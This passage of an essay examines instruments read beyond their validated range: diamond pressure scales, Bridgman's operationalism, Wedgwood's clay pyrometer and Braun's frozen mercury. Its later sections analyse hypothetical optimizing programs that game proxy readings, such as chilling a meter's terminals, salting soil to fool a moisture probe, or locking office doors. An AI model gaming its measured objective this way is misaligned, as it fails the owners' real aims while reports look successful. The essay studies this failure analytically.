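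### Checking the scale up to 477 GPa

To settle which diamond scale was right, researchers had to measure the edge and an independent pressure together, well above 400 GPa. Eremets and colleagues did this with eight cells containing gold. They aimed the X-ray beam and the laser at the same spot, to within about a micrometre, because the pressure drops steeply away from the centre of the tip. The gold gave pressures of up to 477 ± 21 GPa, and anvils of different shapes followed the same curve. In one cell the team surrounded the gold with hydrogen, and the scale still held, though only up to about 290 GPa. *Accurate Measurements at Five Million Atmospheres Using Raman Spectroscopy* (2023), a summary from the Advanced Photon Source, which supplied some of the X-rays, notes that earlier techniques had sometimes overestimated the pressure.

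Their formula uses the relative shift of the edge, *x*, which is the rise in frequency divided by the unstressed frequency of 1,332.5:

*P* = *A*·*x* + *B*·*x*², with *A* = 517 GPa and *B* = 764 GPa.

The highest edge they recorded was at 2,026 per centimetre. There *x* is (2,026 − 1,332.5)/1,332.5, or 0.5205, and the formula gives

*P* = 517 × 0.5205 + 764 × 0.5205² = 269 + 207 = 476 GPa.

The 2010 scale gives 592 GPa for the same edge, which is 116 GPa, or 24 percent, too high. (Dias and Silvera's figure of 590 for a slightly higher edge does not quite fit with this, but the mismatch is small beside the error.)

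In *Spectroscopic limits of diamond anvils to 520 GPa and projected bandgap closure* (2026), Hilberer, Loubeyre and colleagues have since repeated the calibration with gold and refined the formula. The refined formula also gives 476 GPa at 2,026 cm⁻¹.

Both new formulas give about 484 GPa for the disputed spectrum, taking its edge as 2,034 (*x* = 0.5265). Eremets and colleagues put the claim at 504 GPa on their scale, but their formula gives that pressure only for an edge near 2,054.

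| Basis for the highest pressure in the 2017 experiment | Estimate (GPa) |
|---|---|
| Diamond edge, 2010 scale (data to 410) | 590 |
| Diamond edge, 2006 scale (data to 310) | 495 |
| Screw turns, straight line extended from 335 | about 490 |
| Diamond edge, Eremets and colleagues' formula (data to 477) | 484 |
| Diamond edge, Hilberer and colleagues' formula | 484 |
| Load curve as Loubeyre and colleagues corrected it | about 340 |
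| Blue light returning through the diamond, Goncharov and Struzhkin | below 230 |

Dias and Silvera chose the better of the two calibration curves, even though it gave the lower pressure and they were seeking a record. If the peak at 2,034 cm⁻¹ came from the diamond next to the sample, their figure of 495 GPa was only about 11 GPa too high.

The new scale cannot show that the peak came from there, and Hilberer and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt it. Diamond under this kind of stress gradually stops transmitting light, starting with the blue. In their cell, a neon sample disappeared from view in visible light above 480 GPa, and they could no longer record the diamond edge with a red laser. Yet Dias and Silvera had photographed a bright sample, and measured its reflection in green and blue light, at a claimed 495 GPa. Silvera and Dias suggested in 2017 that their synthetic diamonds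 might absorb less than the diamonds in older studies. But Hilberer and colleagues also used synthetic diamonds, chosen for their purity, and theirs still darkened. Nobody has reproduced the 2017 result, and the true pressure in Dias and Silvera's cell is unknown.

### Why a good fit was not enough

Both of Akahama and Kawamura's scales fitted the data behind them. A made-up error shows how little that guarantees further out. Suppose that the formula of Eremets and colleagues is exactly right and that a laboratory has data only up to *x* = 0.38, or about 307 GPa. The laboratory's curve differs from the true one by

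*E*(*x*) = *k*·*x*·(*x* − 0.19)·(*x* − 0.38), with *k* = 3,788 GPa.

Between 0 and 0.38, this error is first positive and then negative, and never exceeds 10 GPa in either direction. That is less than the 13 GPa Dias and Silvera allowed for the disagreement between laboratories, so the data might not reveal it. Beyond 0.38, all three factors grow. At *x* = 0.5265, the error is 3,788 × 0.5265 × 0.3365 × 0.1465, or about 98 GPa. If *k* is negative, the curve fits just as well inside the range but is 98 GPa too low at this point. More data or a theory of how the curve should bend would narrow the possibilities, but a close fit alone does not.

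The actual spread was about as large. According to Eremets and colleagues, extending the published scales to 500 GPa gave pressures that differed by up to about 100 GPa.

The 2010 scale did worse at 2,026 than an extension of the 2006 scale, even though its data reached 410 GPa and the 2006 data only 310 GPa. Occelli, Weck and colleagues, in *Calibration of the diamond anvil Raman pressure gauge up to 420 GPa*, suspected that the equation of state used for platinum was at fault, and Hilberer and colleagues also call it inaccurate. Eremets and colleagues report that a newer equation for platinum did not remove the disagreement, so the cause may be more complicated. Whatever the cause, the error was already present within the 2010 scale's own range and grew when people extended the curve.

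Agreement between two extended curves can also mislead. Dias and Silvera used the screw line to choose between 495 and 590 GPa, so its close agreement with the 2006 scale's 495 GPa was not separate evidence for that pressure. If the line had flattened unnoticed after 335 GPa, it would have been a poor guide to either scale.

They did publish the edge frequency, which let others recalculate the pressure years later. The same kind of conversion also reconciled two other hydrogen results. One group had seen a sharp drop in infrared transmission at about 427 GPa, and another had followed the disappearance of hydrogen's Raman signal up to a supposed 475 GPa. On the new scale, 475 GPa became 409 GPa, and Eremets and colleagues concluded that both groups had probably seen the same change, at roughly 400 to 410 GPa.

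The gold pressure scale may need correcting as well. Ikuta, Ohtani and colleagues (2023), in *Density deficit of Earth's core revealed by a multimegabar primary pressure scale*, measured the density of compressed rhenium and the speed of sound in it, which together give the pressure without relying on another scale. At 230 GPa on their scale, earlier rhenium scales give 274 to 300 GPa, at least 20 percent too high. They studied rhenium and iron, not gold, but the earlier rhenium scales and the gold scale drew on similar shock experiments. If the gold scale has a comparable error, the new diamond formulas also give pressures that are too high, even at edge frequencies where they match the gold scale perfectly.

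## Whether the quantity is still defined beyond the range

Both sides in the hydrogen dispute assumed that the sample had a true pressure, which the diamond scale either matched or missed. That assumption is usually safe, but an instrument can also keep giving readings in conditions where the quantity is no longer defined, and the display looks the same in either case. A better instrument can measure the quantity only if it is still defined.

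Ordinarily, a quantity is still defined beyond an instrument's range, as temperature is when the mercury in a thermometer freezes. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120 °F. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains that the mercury had frozen. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in Canada, put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read its freezing point, about −40 °F, while the thermometer still worked. In 1837 Claude Pouillet got nearly the same figure with a thermocouple, and six alcohol thermometers agreed with his result to within half a degree Celsius. A different instrument could therefore have measured the temperature of the Siberian air.

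Machinists measure small lengths by stacking gauge blocks, pieces of metal with extremely flat faces. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, imagined following this procedure to ever smaller sizes. The machinist has to clean off the dirt, then the film of moisture, then the film of gas, and finally work in a vacuum. At about that point the blocks turn out to consist of atoms, with no definite edges and so no definite length. Physicists of the time still gave the diameter of an electron as 10⁻¹³ cm. They had calculated it from the equations of electrodynamics, which nobody could check at that scale because there was no independent way to measure length there.

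An optimizer can run into either problem. If the furnace program melts the steel block and the metal runs across the floor, the thermocouple overhead still gives a reading and the metal still has a temperature, but the block no longer has a centre.

### Bridgman's broken gauges

The physicist Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. Each time he broke his own record he needed a new kind of gauge, and he could not check its highest readings against any older one. Chang (*Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) thinks this predicament helped turn Bridgman towards philosophy.

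Einstein's theory of relativity also influenced Bridgman. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without saying how anyone would find out whether they did. Einstein specified a way to find out, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided the shock of this finding if they had paid attention to what they did when they measured something.

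Percy Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, length is whatever people find by laying a rod end to end along an object. The concept has no meaning where nobody can carry out the operations, and any statement about such a region is an extrapolation that future experiments have to justify. Two procedures also define two concepts, so a carpenter with a ruler and a surveyor who sights along beams of light are measuring different things and strictly should use different words for them.

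Bridgman did allow them to share a word if their results agreed, within experimental error, wherever both procedures could be used. In the notation used so far, suppose that one procedure gives readings *R₁* in a region *D₁* and a new one gives *R₂* in a region *D₂*. Bridgman's condition is that

|*R₁(s)* − *R₂(s)*| ≤ *e* for every state *s* that lies in both *D₁* and *D₂*,

where *e* is the experimental error. The condition does not restrict *R₂* in the rest of *D₂*, which is the only place where anyone needs the new procedure. The two kinds of Geiger counter, for example, agree on weak sources and differ about 25-fold on a strong one. Bridgman knew this. He regarded the shared word as a convenience, and warned that more accurate experiments might one day show the two procedures diverging in unfamiliar conditions.

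### A task that consists of a procedure

Bridgman's view creates a dilemma for anyone who defines a machine's task by a measurement. Suppose the owner of the furnace tells the program to make the steel hot, and defines "hot" as a high reading on the meter. The program chills the room, and the meter shows 825 °C while the steel stays at 800 °C.

If the procedure is the whole meaning of "hot", then 825 is correct by definition and the program has succeeded. Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the point that, under extreme operationalism, nobody can sensibly ask whether a measurement method is valid. If the owner insists that the reading is 25 degrees too high, then "hot" means something more than the procedure. The owner must then say what that is, although a large part of the reason for using a procedure was to avoid this question.

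For some tasks, the measuring procedure fully defines the quantity. A darts player's score is whatever the rules make it, so a score of 180 can't overstate the true score. For an owner who wants to forge steel, the procedure doesn't fully define the quantity that matters.

One way to save the definition is to include the conditions in it. Bridgman counted precautions as part of a measuring procedure. A measuring rod must be at its standard temperature, and the person using it must correct for sagging and make sure that it isn't magnetic. He thought a full list would fill a large treatise. Similarly, the owner could include in the procedure a requirement that the meter's terminals stay between 20 and 30 °C. If the room were freezing, the program would then not have carried out the procedure, so the meter's reading would not count.

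This is an improvement, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list. Bridgman's rule was that no detail, however trivial it seems, can be ignored until an experiment shows that it makes no difference. Suppose the owner runs the experiments and finds that the reading changes with the temperature of the terminals and with the temperature of the steel. The owner can't determine from the experiments alone that the terminals should be held fixed and the steel allowed to vary, rather than the reverse. To decide that, the owner needs some idea of what the reading is supposed to measure, which is the extra meaning the definition was designed to avoid.

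According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, realists argue that it makes little sense for scientists to talk about errors and work to reduce them unless a quantity has a value that doesn't depend on the method used to measure it. A strict operationalist would have to say that a scientist who switches from a crude thermometer to a fine one is now measuring a different quantity, rather than measuring the same one more accurately.

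### Hempel's objection

In 1966 the philosopher Carl Hempel raised another objection to operationalism. If every procedure defines its own concept, then there is one temperature for mercury thermometers, another for alcohol thermometers and another for thermocouples. He thought the resulting set of concepts would be "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless". The simple law that lead melts at a certain temperature, for example, would become a separate law for each instrument. Operationalism would hinder science's aim of connecting a few concepts through many laws, and would make it harder for scientists to revise a procedure when the laws improve, as they often do.

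Hempel's objection explains well what science would lose, but it is a weaker answer to Bridgman's worry, which was about safety. A single temperature scale from frozen mercury to molten iron would be convenient, but that isn't evidence that a particular new thermometer belongs on that scale. Bridgman also doubted that nature was simple enough for Hempel's ideal.

Chang offers a way to keep both the caution and the single concept. He points out that people do many things with a quantity besides measuring it. A foundry worker knows how to melt iron without knowing its melting temperature. Longer heating on a steady fire makes things hotter, up to a point, and a hot object left in cold air cools down, whether or not a thermometer exists for that range. Operations like these can connect a familiar region to an unfamiliar one. Someone who extends a concept should build up such connections in the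 new region and check that they fit with each other and with the old ones. A new measuring method can then give correct or incorrect values for the quantity in that region.

Bridgman came close to this himself. He counted the stress inside a solid body as physically real, although nobody can observe it directly, because people can detect it through operations other than the ones that define it. By the same standard, he denied that the electric field was physically real, a conclusion few physicists would accept.

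### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The potter Josiah Wedgwood had to extend a concept in this way. His kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. In 1782 he described to the Royal Society a thermometer made of clay, which shrinks in the fire and stays shrunken when it cools. Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* describes how it worked. Wedgwood made clay cylinders half an inch across. After firing one, he let it cool and slid it along a channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches. The more the clay had shrunk, the further it went. He marked 240 degrees along the channel, so each degree represented a shrinkage of 1/1,200 of an inch. Zero was a red heat fully visible in daylight.

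This scale began above the point where mercury thermometers stopped. Two years later Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, wrote that it still stood "in a detached state". Bridgman's standard allows this, because the new procedure had its own scale with its own name. The scale was also useful. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), Wedgwood used the instrument in his own manufacturing. In 1828 Prinsep, otherwise a severe critic, agreed in *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* that it was good for detecting departures from a regular heat. A potter who wants to repeat a firing can aim for the same number without knowing what else it means.

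If Wedgwood had instead told an apprentice to get the highest number possible, the apprentice could have left a piece of clay in a moderate kiln for days and reported a very high heat without tampering with the gauge. Shrinkage depends on time as well as temperature, and Chaldecott notes that a long firing at one temperature might shrink the clay as much as a shorter firing at a much higher one. The report would be true if heat meant only degrees of clay shrinkage, but the kiln would be too cool to melt iron. Wedgwood had looked for an effect of firing time and concluded that clay finished shrinking within three to five minutes. Nobody at the time could hold a kiln steady for long enough to show that he was wrong.

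Other people wanted to know what his degrees were in Fahrenheit, and so did he. To find out, he used the expansion of a silver block as a bridge:

1. He put the block in a second gauge, made of clay and charcoal, and heated both from 50 °F to the boiling point of water, 212 °F. The silver expanded by 8 divisions of the gauge, or 20.25 °F per division.
2. He repeated this at the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F. The silver expanded by 27.5 divisions, or 20 °F per division. The two results agreed so well that he adopted 20.
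3. He heated the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven. At one heat the silver stood at 66 divisions, which is 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370 °F, and the clay at 2¼ degrees. At a stronger heat the silver stood at 92 divisions, or 1,890 °F, and the clay at 6¼.

So 4 clay degrees matched 520 °F, and one clay degree was 130 °F. Counting back from the lower point puts the zero of his scale at 1,077.5 °F. For a clay reading of *W*, the formula is

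*T* = 1,077.5 + 130*W*.

His small air furnace reached 160 clay degrees, which the formula converts to 21,877 °F, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The formula was based on two points only 4 clay degrees apart, and he had extended the line about 38 times that distance beyond the upper one.

Wedgwood had met the overlap condition as well as could be expected at the time, since the silver overlapped with mercury at one end and with clay at the other. But the agreement between 20.25 and 20 was partly a coincidence, because mercury boils at about 675 °F. With that figure, the second step gives 22.7 °F per division, and he would have seen that something was wrong. Using 22.7 throughout would not have fixed the conversion, since it makes each clay degree about 148 °F instead of 130 °F.

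The larger error was Wedgwood's assumption that the clay shrank evenly with temperature. Chaldecott shows that it does not, and that the shrinkage is least even in the range where Wedgwood took his two calibration points. Wedgwood measured the melting point of silver as 28 clay degrees and that of cast iron as 130. The modern melting points are only about 390 °F apart, so a clay degree over that range equaled about 4 °F on average. His upper calibration point was also too high. He put it at 1,890 °F, but the silver block was still solid, and silver melts at 1,763 °F.

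### Daniell's argument from fuel and melting metals

The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell without a better thermometer that Wedgwood's temperatures were impossible. In a passage that Chang quotes, he pointed out that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists who used silver crucibles knew. Melting it from there takes only a little more fuel and draught, which could not produce the increase that Wedgwood's table implied, to nearly four and a half times the temperature at red heat. The table also put the melting point of cast iron about 5,000 °F above the heat at which iron can be welded, although iron at a welding heat is already starting to melt.

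Prinsep, who was assay master at the mint in Benares, had an even simpler test. Wedgwood's table placed the melting point of copper below that of silver. If someone heats both metals in one crucible, the silver flows around the copper for some time before the copper gives way. This counts against the clay readings themselves, 27 for copper and 28 for silver, whatever they come to in Fahrenheit. (Those readings came from trials with an official at the London Mint. Wedgwood's own best trial had given 32 or 33 for copper, which would have put the two metals in the right order.)

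The French chemist Guyton de Morveau tried to correct the conversion with a platinum instrument. He reduced the clay degree to 62.5 °F and lowered the zero to 517 °F. Daniell objected in 1830, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids*, that the zero was supposed to be a visible red heat, which could not be cooler than melting lead or boiling mercury, since neither glows. Guyton had compared the instruments only up to the melting point of antimony, and he too had extended a straight line beyond it.

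| Melting point (°F) | Wedgwood, 1784 | Guyton, 1810 | Daniell, 1821 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,893 | 2,233 | 1,763 |
| Copper | 4,587 | 2,205 | 2,548 | 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 2,518 | 2,590 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 8,696 | 3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |

Daniell's argument supports Chang's account because it shows people finding an error at temperatures where they had no trusted instrument. They relied on rough beliefs, such as that more heat takes more fuel and that two metals in one small crucible are about equally hot. These beliefs came from ordinary temperatures, so applying them to a furnace was also an extrapolation. But it was much safer than extrapolating with Wedgwood's formula, because the beliefs did not depend on any exact number and several of them supported the same conclusion.

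However, the rival methods could not settle the true value, because each relied on an unproved assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly or that a hot body gives up the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Daniell's figure for cast iron was almost 1,300 °F too high, and the results for silver ranged from 1,000 to 2,233 °F. The NYU notes quote Chang's verdict that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's scale, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. This is a little harsh, because agreement between methods that use expansion, melting ice and air pressure is better evidence than agreement between methods that share an assumption, and even the widest of these disagreements was small compared with Wedgwood's error.

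Theory later confirmed that there had been one quantity all along. Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* describes how thermodynamics gave thermometry a sound physical basis, and how practical scales converged with it around 1900. Some philosophers think that only a theory can show that two procedures measure the same thing. Daniell had no such theory, but he had good reasons to believe that a furnace and a cup of tea have the same property to different degrees. He could still have been wrong, as physicists were about simultaneity.

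The owner of the steel furnace can answer the second half of the dilemma in Daniell's way. When the program chills the room, the meter rises by 25 degrees, but the burners use no more fuel and the steel glows no brighter. The owner can therefore tell that the reading is wrong without a definition of heat. But the instruction to raise the number on the meter includes none of these facts about steel and fire.

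"Comfortable" also has such connections, since people in a stuffy office take off their jumpers, open windows and complain. Suppose the easiest way for the program in charge of the north-wall sensor to keep the reading in range is to lock the doors so that nobody comes in. The sensor would still measure the air accurately, but nobody would be there to be comfortable or uncomfortable, so a better sensor would not help. The owner has to decide whether keeping an empty office at 21 °C serves the purpose of the task.

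## Why optimization drives conditions out of the range

The program in charge of the north-wall sensor would lock the office doors only if it controlled the locks, if its score did not suffer for locking them, and if an empty office gave better readings than a full one. Similar conditions decide whether any optimizer leaves the range of validity. Let *F* be the set of states that the optimizer can reach. For a program that maximizes a reading, the best-scoring state lies outside *D* if *F* contains a state *s* for which all of the following hold:

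1. *s* lies outside *D*.
2. The objective subtracts nothing for being there.
3. The reading at *s* is higher than at any reachable state inside *D*.

If the objective subtracts a penalty, the optimizer chooses *s* only if the reading there exceeds the competing readings by more than the penalty. It can do this without any information about *D*, and it usually has none.

The third condition is easier to meet than it may seem. The state with the highest reading is the one with the largest sum of true value and error, and outside *D* the error can be large in either direction. Suppose the furnace program can reach a thousand states outside *D*, all with the steel at 800 °C, and the errors are spread evenly from −100 to +100 °C. The reading for a randomly chosen state would be right on average, but the highest reading would be about 900 °C.

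If the burners can heat the steel to 1,000 °C inside *D*, the program gains nothing from a false reading of 900 °C. Being able to raise the true value inside the range therefore gives some protection, but not against errors that add to the true value. Frozen terminals add 25 degrees to the reading at any steel temperature, so a program with free control of everything would run the burners at full power and also chill the room. The meter would show 1,025 °C while the steel was at 1,000 °C. That state is outside *D*, but the only harm to the owner is a cold room. The owner ends up with cooler steel if the higher reading comes with a lower true value. This can happen because the calibration curve is wrong further out, or because raising the error uses up resources that could have raised the measurand.

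### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a farm program decides how much fertilizer to spread on a field. With *x* bags, the true extra yield in tonnes is

*Q* = *x* − 0.1*x*².

The first bag adds 0.9 tonnes, later bags add less, and beyond five bags the yield falls. Nobody on the farm has ever used more than one bag. An agronomist fits a straight line to the harvests between 0 and 1 and builds it into a monitor, which senses the fertilizer in the soil and displays the expected yield:

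*R* = 0.9*x* + 0.017.

The error is *R* − *Q* = 0.1*x*² − 0.1*x* + 0.017. For *x* between 0 and 1, it runs from −0.008 in the middle to +0.017 at both ends, so the monitor is never wrong by more than 17 kilograms in that range. The monitor would pass any test on the fields where the agronomist collected the data.

The reading rises with every bag of fertilizer, so a program that maximizes the reading always uses all the fertilizer it can get. The result then depends on how much fertilizer is available.

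| Bags available | Reading (tonnes) | True extra yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | −2.4 |

The program leaves the range of validity just past one bag, but adding more still raises the farm's yield up to five bags. Five bags is the best choice, even though the monitor overstates the yield there by two tonnes. Nine bags give the same yield as one. Ten bags give no extra yield, while the monitor shows nine tonnes.

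*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this mechanism model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. Somebody fits a simple formula because the more complicated terms are small in the data, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. Here the neglected term, 0.1*x*², is at most 0.1 tonnes in the agronomist's data but 10 tonnes at ten bags.

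A weaker optimizer can therefore get a better result than a stronger one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. On the farm, the ideal limit is five bags, but only someone who already knew the true curve could set it there. A cautious limit of one bag gives up 1.6 tonnes.

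The size of the steps also matters, because a program that goes straight from one bag to ten skips the warnings that smaller steps would give. If the program instead adds one bag a season and somebody weighs the harvest, the results are 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.4 tonnes. The second harvest already falls short of the monitor's 1.8, and the sixth is smaller than the fifth.

### An influence quantity that is cheap to change

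The same farm has a probe that infers the moisture of the soil from how well the soil conducts electricity. Wet soil conducts better than dry soil, but salt also makes soil conduct better. Let *q* be the moisture added, in percentage points, and *z* the salt added, in grams per square metre. Suppose the reading rises by

*R* = *q* + 0.02*z*.

The maker rates the probe for up to 10 grams of salt, which adds at most 0.2 points. A technician who tests the probe in ordinary soil could reasonably treat salt as unimportant.

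Suppose a program has £100 to spend on raising the reading. Enough water to raise the moisture by one point costs £10, and spreading a gram of salt per square metre across the field costs 10p. Each £1 raises the reading by 0.1 points if spent on water and by 0.2 points if spent on salt.

| How the program spends £100 | Salt (g per m²) | Reading | True added moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
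| Salt up to the rated limit, the rest on water | 10 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| All on salt | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The best possible reading within the range of validity is 10.1, which comes from a field almost as wet as the budget allows. The program gets a reading of 20 by going outside the range, with a dry field that has a hundred times the rated amount of salt.

In general, let *k* be the effect of one unit of the influence quantity on the reading, *c* its price, and *C* the price of one unit of the measurand. The influence quantity is the better buy when

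*k*/*c* > 1/*C*.

This inequality depends on the price of salt, not on the 0.2 points that the technician could ignore. Those points depend on how much salt ordinary soil contains, which no longer matters once a program can buy more. If salt cost 30p a gram, £1 of salt would raise the reading by only 0.07 points, and the program would buy just water. The same probe and program can therefore work well for years and then fail when salt becomes cheap.

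The program spends everything on one item because the reading and the costs are both linear. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), a paper about the chemistry of cells, proves the general result for a linear objective on a convex set of options, meaning a set that contains every mixture of any two of its options. If a best option exists, it is typically a single corner of the set, which is an option that is not a mixture of two others. The exception is an objective exactly at right angles to an edge, which makes every point on that edge equally good. This happens on the farm if salt costs 20p.

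When the relationships are curved, the best option can be a mix of salt and water. Suppose salt stops affecting the probe after 150 grams, when it has added 3 points. The program then spends £15 on salt and £85 on water. The reading is 11.5 and the true added moisture is 8.5. The field gets most of its water, but the salt is still at fifteen times the rated limit.

### Variables left out of the objective

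A thousand grams of salt per square metre would also kill most crops, which the farmer cares about but the objective does not include. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes a general argument about such cases by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this outcome to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

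Optimization can change a variable that has no effect on the score because all the variables draw on the same limited resources, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state is a list of features, such as the heat of the steel and the warmth of the control room. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and increasing it uses some of those resources. The score counts some features and ignores the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a state with the highest possible score, every ignored feature is at its lowest value there.

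The philosopher Sven Neth reproduces the short proof in *Against Proxy Optimization* and also examines whether its conclusion is as bad as it sounds. Suppose the program has reached the highest score while the control room is still warmer than it has to be. The program could let the room cool a little without changing the score, which would save some fuel. Burning that fuel in the furnace would raise the score, so the program had not reached the highest score.

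Many of the conditions that keep an instrument valid are ignored features of this kind. Cleaning the probe, heating the room where the meter stands and having the thermocouple calibrated every year all cost money. If none of this raises the reading, a program that controls the budget can raise it by cancelling the upkeep and spending the money on fuel. The wires then age and the readings drift, even though the program was not searching for errors to exploit. But if poor upkeep lowers the reading, the program does better by continuing the maintenance.

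An influence quantity differs somewhat from an ignored variable because it affects the reading. Salt does so even though the farmer's idea of the task left it out. The program therefore pushes salt in whichever direction raises the reading, whereas the theorem concerns things the program takes resources away from.

The argument has several weaknesses. Its proof assumes that every feature uses resources. Variables unconnected to the score need not move, so a program that gains nothing by repainting the furnace door will leave it alone. Russell allows for this by saying "often". Neth points out that the theorem describes where the optimization ends up but not how fast it gets there, so a program that stops early may never come near the extremes. Outside forces can also interfere. A warm spring, for example, will heat the control room regardless of the program's objective. Neth accepts that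 a lack of control might prevent the failure, but thinks it unwise to count on this, because outside changes can also push a system away from the conditions where its proxy works.

Neth's main objection is that an ignored feature can fall to its lowest value without making things worse overall. In his example, the true value of a state is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A program that maximizes only happiness ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the program started from 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it started from 2 of each, for a total of 4.

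Concluding that maximizing the proxy is bad requires a further premise, and Neth offers two. *Minimal Balance* is the condition that in the best possible states, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. If it holds, maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is the stronger condition that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that every state where it is at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, the program eventually does worse than if nobody had switched it on. Actual Balance is plausible for a furnace that people have maintained with care, because they usually had reasons for the arrangements a program would cut. It is less convincing where the starting point is already bad, as on a farm with dead soil, which may have little to lose.

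### How the objective and the failure combine

Some optimizers try to raise a reading, but control systems more often hold a reading at a chosen value, called the *set point*, and safety rules usually keep one below a limit. The same instrument failure may therefore attract an optimizer with one of these objectives and stop an optimizer with another.

| Objective | Saturation at the top of the scale | Fold-back | Interference | Extrapolated calibration |
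|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reading | Gains nothing by going further | Stops near the peak | Pushes the influence quantity whichever way raises the reading | Moves to where the curve reads too high |
| Lower the reading | Has no reason to go there | May go to very high values of the measurand | Pushes the influence quantity the opposite way | Moves to where the curve reads too low |
| Hold a set point | Pushes without end if the set point is above the ceiling | May settle correctly or run away | Changes the measurand to cancel the error | Settles on a wrong value if the set point is outside the checked range |
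| Keep below a limit | Cannot violate a limit above the ceiling | Can comply at very high values of the measurand | Can lower the reading and so allow a higher measurand | Goes over the limit if the curve reads too low |

Fold-back shows most clearly how maximizing a count differs from minimizing it. Suppose the Geiger counter whose dead time of 100 microseconds restarts with every particle is in a room where natural background radiation always produces 10 particles per second. A program that maximizes the count strengthens the source until the count peaks at about 3,679 per second, and then stops. A program that minimizes the count can remove the source and get a count of 10 per second, but it can get a better score, 4.5 per second, by making the room dangerous with a source so strong that the true rate is 100,000 per second.

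Whether a minimizer finds that room depends on how it searches. A program that starts with a weak source and changes it a little at a time reverses direction when the count rises, so it doesn't get past the much higher readings that lie before the lower one. A program that tries widely different settings and keeps the lowest reading can skip those higher readings.

When an instrument saturates, a maximizer gains nothing by going past the ceiling. It will stop there if its score penalizes fuel use, but otherwise every state beyond the ceiling scores the same, so the objective doesn't keep it from going further. A safety limit set above the ceiling is worse, because it looks like protection but can never trigger. A rule to evacuate at 0.002 roentgens per second would never have taken effect at Chernobyl if the staff had relied on the ordinary counters, which stopped at about 0.001. Manheim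 and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above their design speed. This error makes strong winds less attractive to someone looking for the highest reading, but it endangers a crane operator who has to stop work above a certain wind speed.

A controller with a set point can drive conditions out of an instrument's range even if it isn't searching for extreme readings. Suppose a furnace meter cannot show more than 1,100 °C and an operator enters a set point of 1,150 °C. Each minute, the controller adds 1 kilowatt for every 10 degrees that the reading is below the set point. The reading is always at least 50 degrees below it, so the controller adds at least 5 kilowatts a minute until the burners reach their maximum or part of the furnace melts.

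Fold-back can reverse the direction of the correction. An X-ray machine might use the same kind of counter to hold its beam at 3,000 counts per second. Two true rates give that count, about 4,900 and about 17,800. Near the lower rate, a stronger beam raises the count, and the controller correctly weakens the beam. But if a fault pushes the true rate to 20,000, the count falls to 2,707. The controller strengthens the beam to correct this, which lowers the count further, so it strengthens the beam again.

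Interference can do harm even at an ordinary set point. Suppose a controller is holding a furnace at 800 °C when the meter's terminals drop to freezing, which makes the meter read too high. The controller turns down the burners until the meter shows 800 again, which leaves the steel at 775. If a person had only been watching the meter, the reading would have been wrong but the steel would have stayed at the right temperature.

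### The pursuit of extreme cold

On 14 December 1759, by the Russian calendar of the time, the air in St Petersburg was at −34 °F. Joseph Adam Braun, a professor at the Imperial Academy, wanted to see how much lower a temperature he could produce artificially, and he judged his success by a mercury thermometer. The physician Charles Blagden described this to the Royal Society in 1783 in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* ("congelation" is an old word for freezing).

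Braun mixed nitric acid with pounded ice, and his thermometer fell to −69 °F, almost 30 degrees below the previous record. He nearly stopped there, content to have beaten Fahrenheit. But he hoped to go lower, and when the ice ran out he used snow. The reading fell to −100, then −244, then −352. Surprised, he took the thermometer out of the mixture and found that the mercury was solid. Eleven days later he froze another thermometer, broke the bulb and flattened the metal with a pestle.

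Braun's proof that mercury can freeze was a real discovery, but he went on believing the readings. According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, a chapter in a biography of Henry Cavendish, he was confident that mercury could not freeze above −346 °F. In later experiments he got readings of −544 and −556 °F.

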